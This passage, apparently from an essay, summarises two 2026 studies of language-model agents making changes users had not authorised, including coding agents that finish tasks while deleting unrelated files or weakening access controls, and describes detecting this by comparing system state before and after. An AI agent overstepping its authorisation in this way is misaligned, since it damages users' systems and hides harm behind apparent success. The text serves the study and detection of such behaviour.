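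Recent tests of language-model agents check for side effects from outside the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier models 201 office tasks in simulated environments and checked each run for changes the user had not authorised. It found them in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4% in tasks with clear instructions and a trap in the structure of the environment. Unauthorised changes were also more common when parts of the environment depended on one another or the agent's tools interacted, where one would expect indirect effects.

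*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the same combination "harmful success" in coding agents, which may finish a harmless task while deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It warns that the completed task reassures the user, who then doesn't notice the damage.

These rates don't show how many of the agents foresaw what they were changing, and they don't measure k, since an unauthorised change may be harmless or even useful. But the tests do detect changes to things the agent never considered, because the simulated environment records its own state. A designer can do the same wherever software keeps such records, by comparing files, permissions and databases before and after the agent acts. Nobody keeps a comparable record of a rice field, so the designer there has to decide in advance to count the insects.
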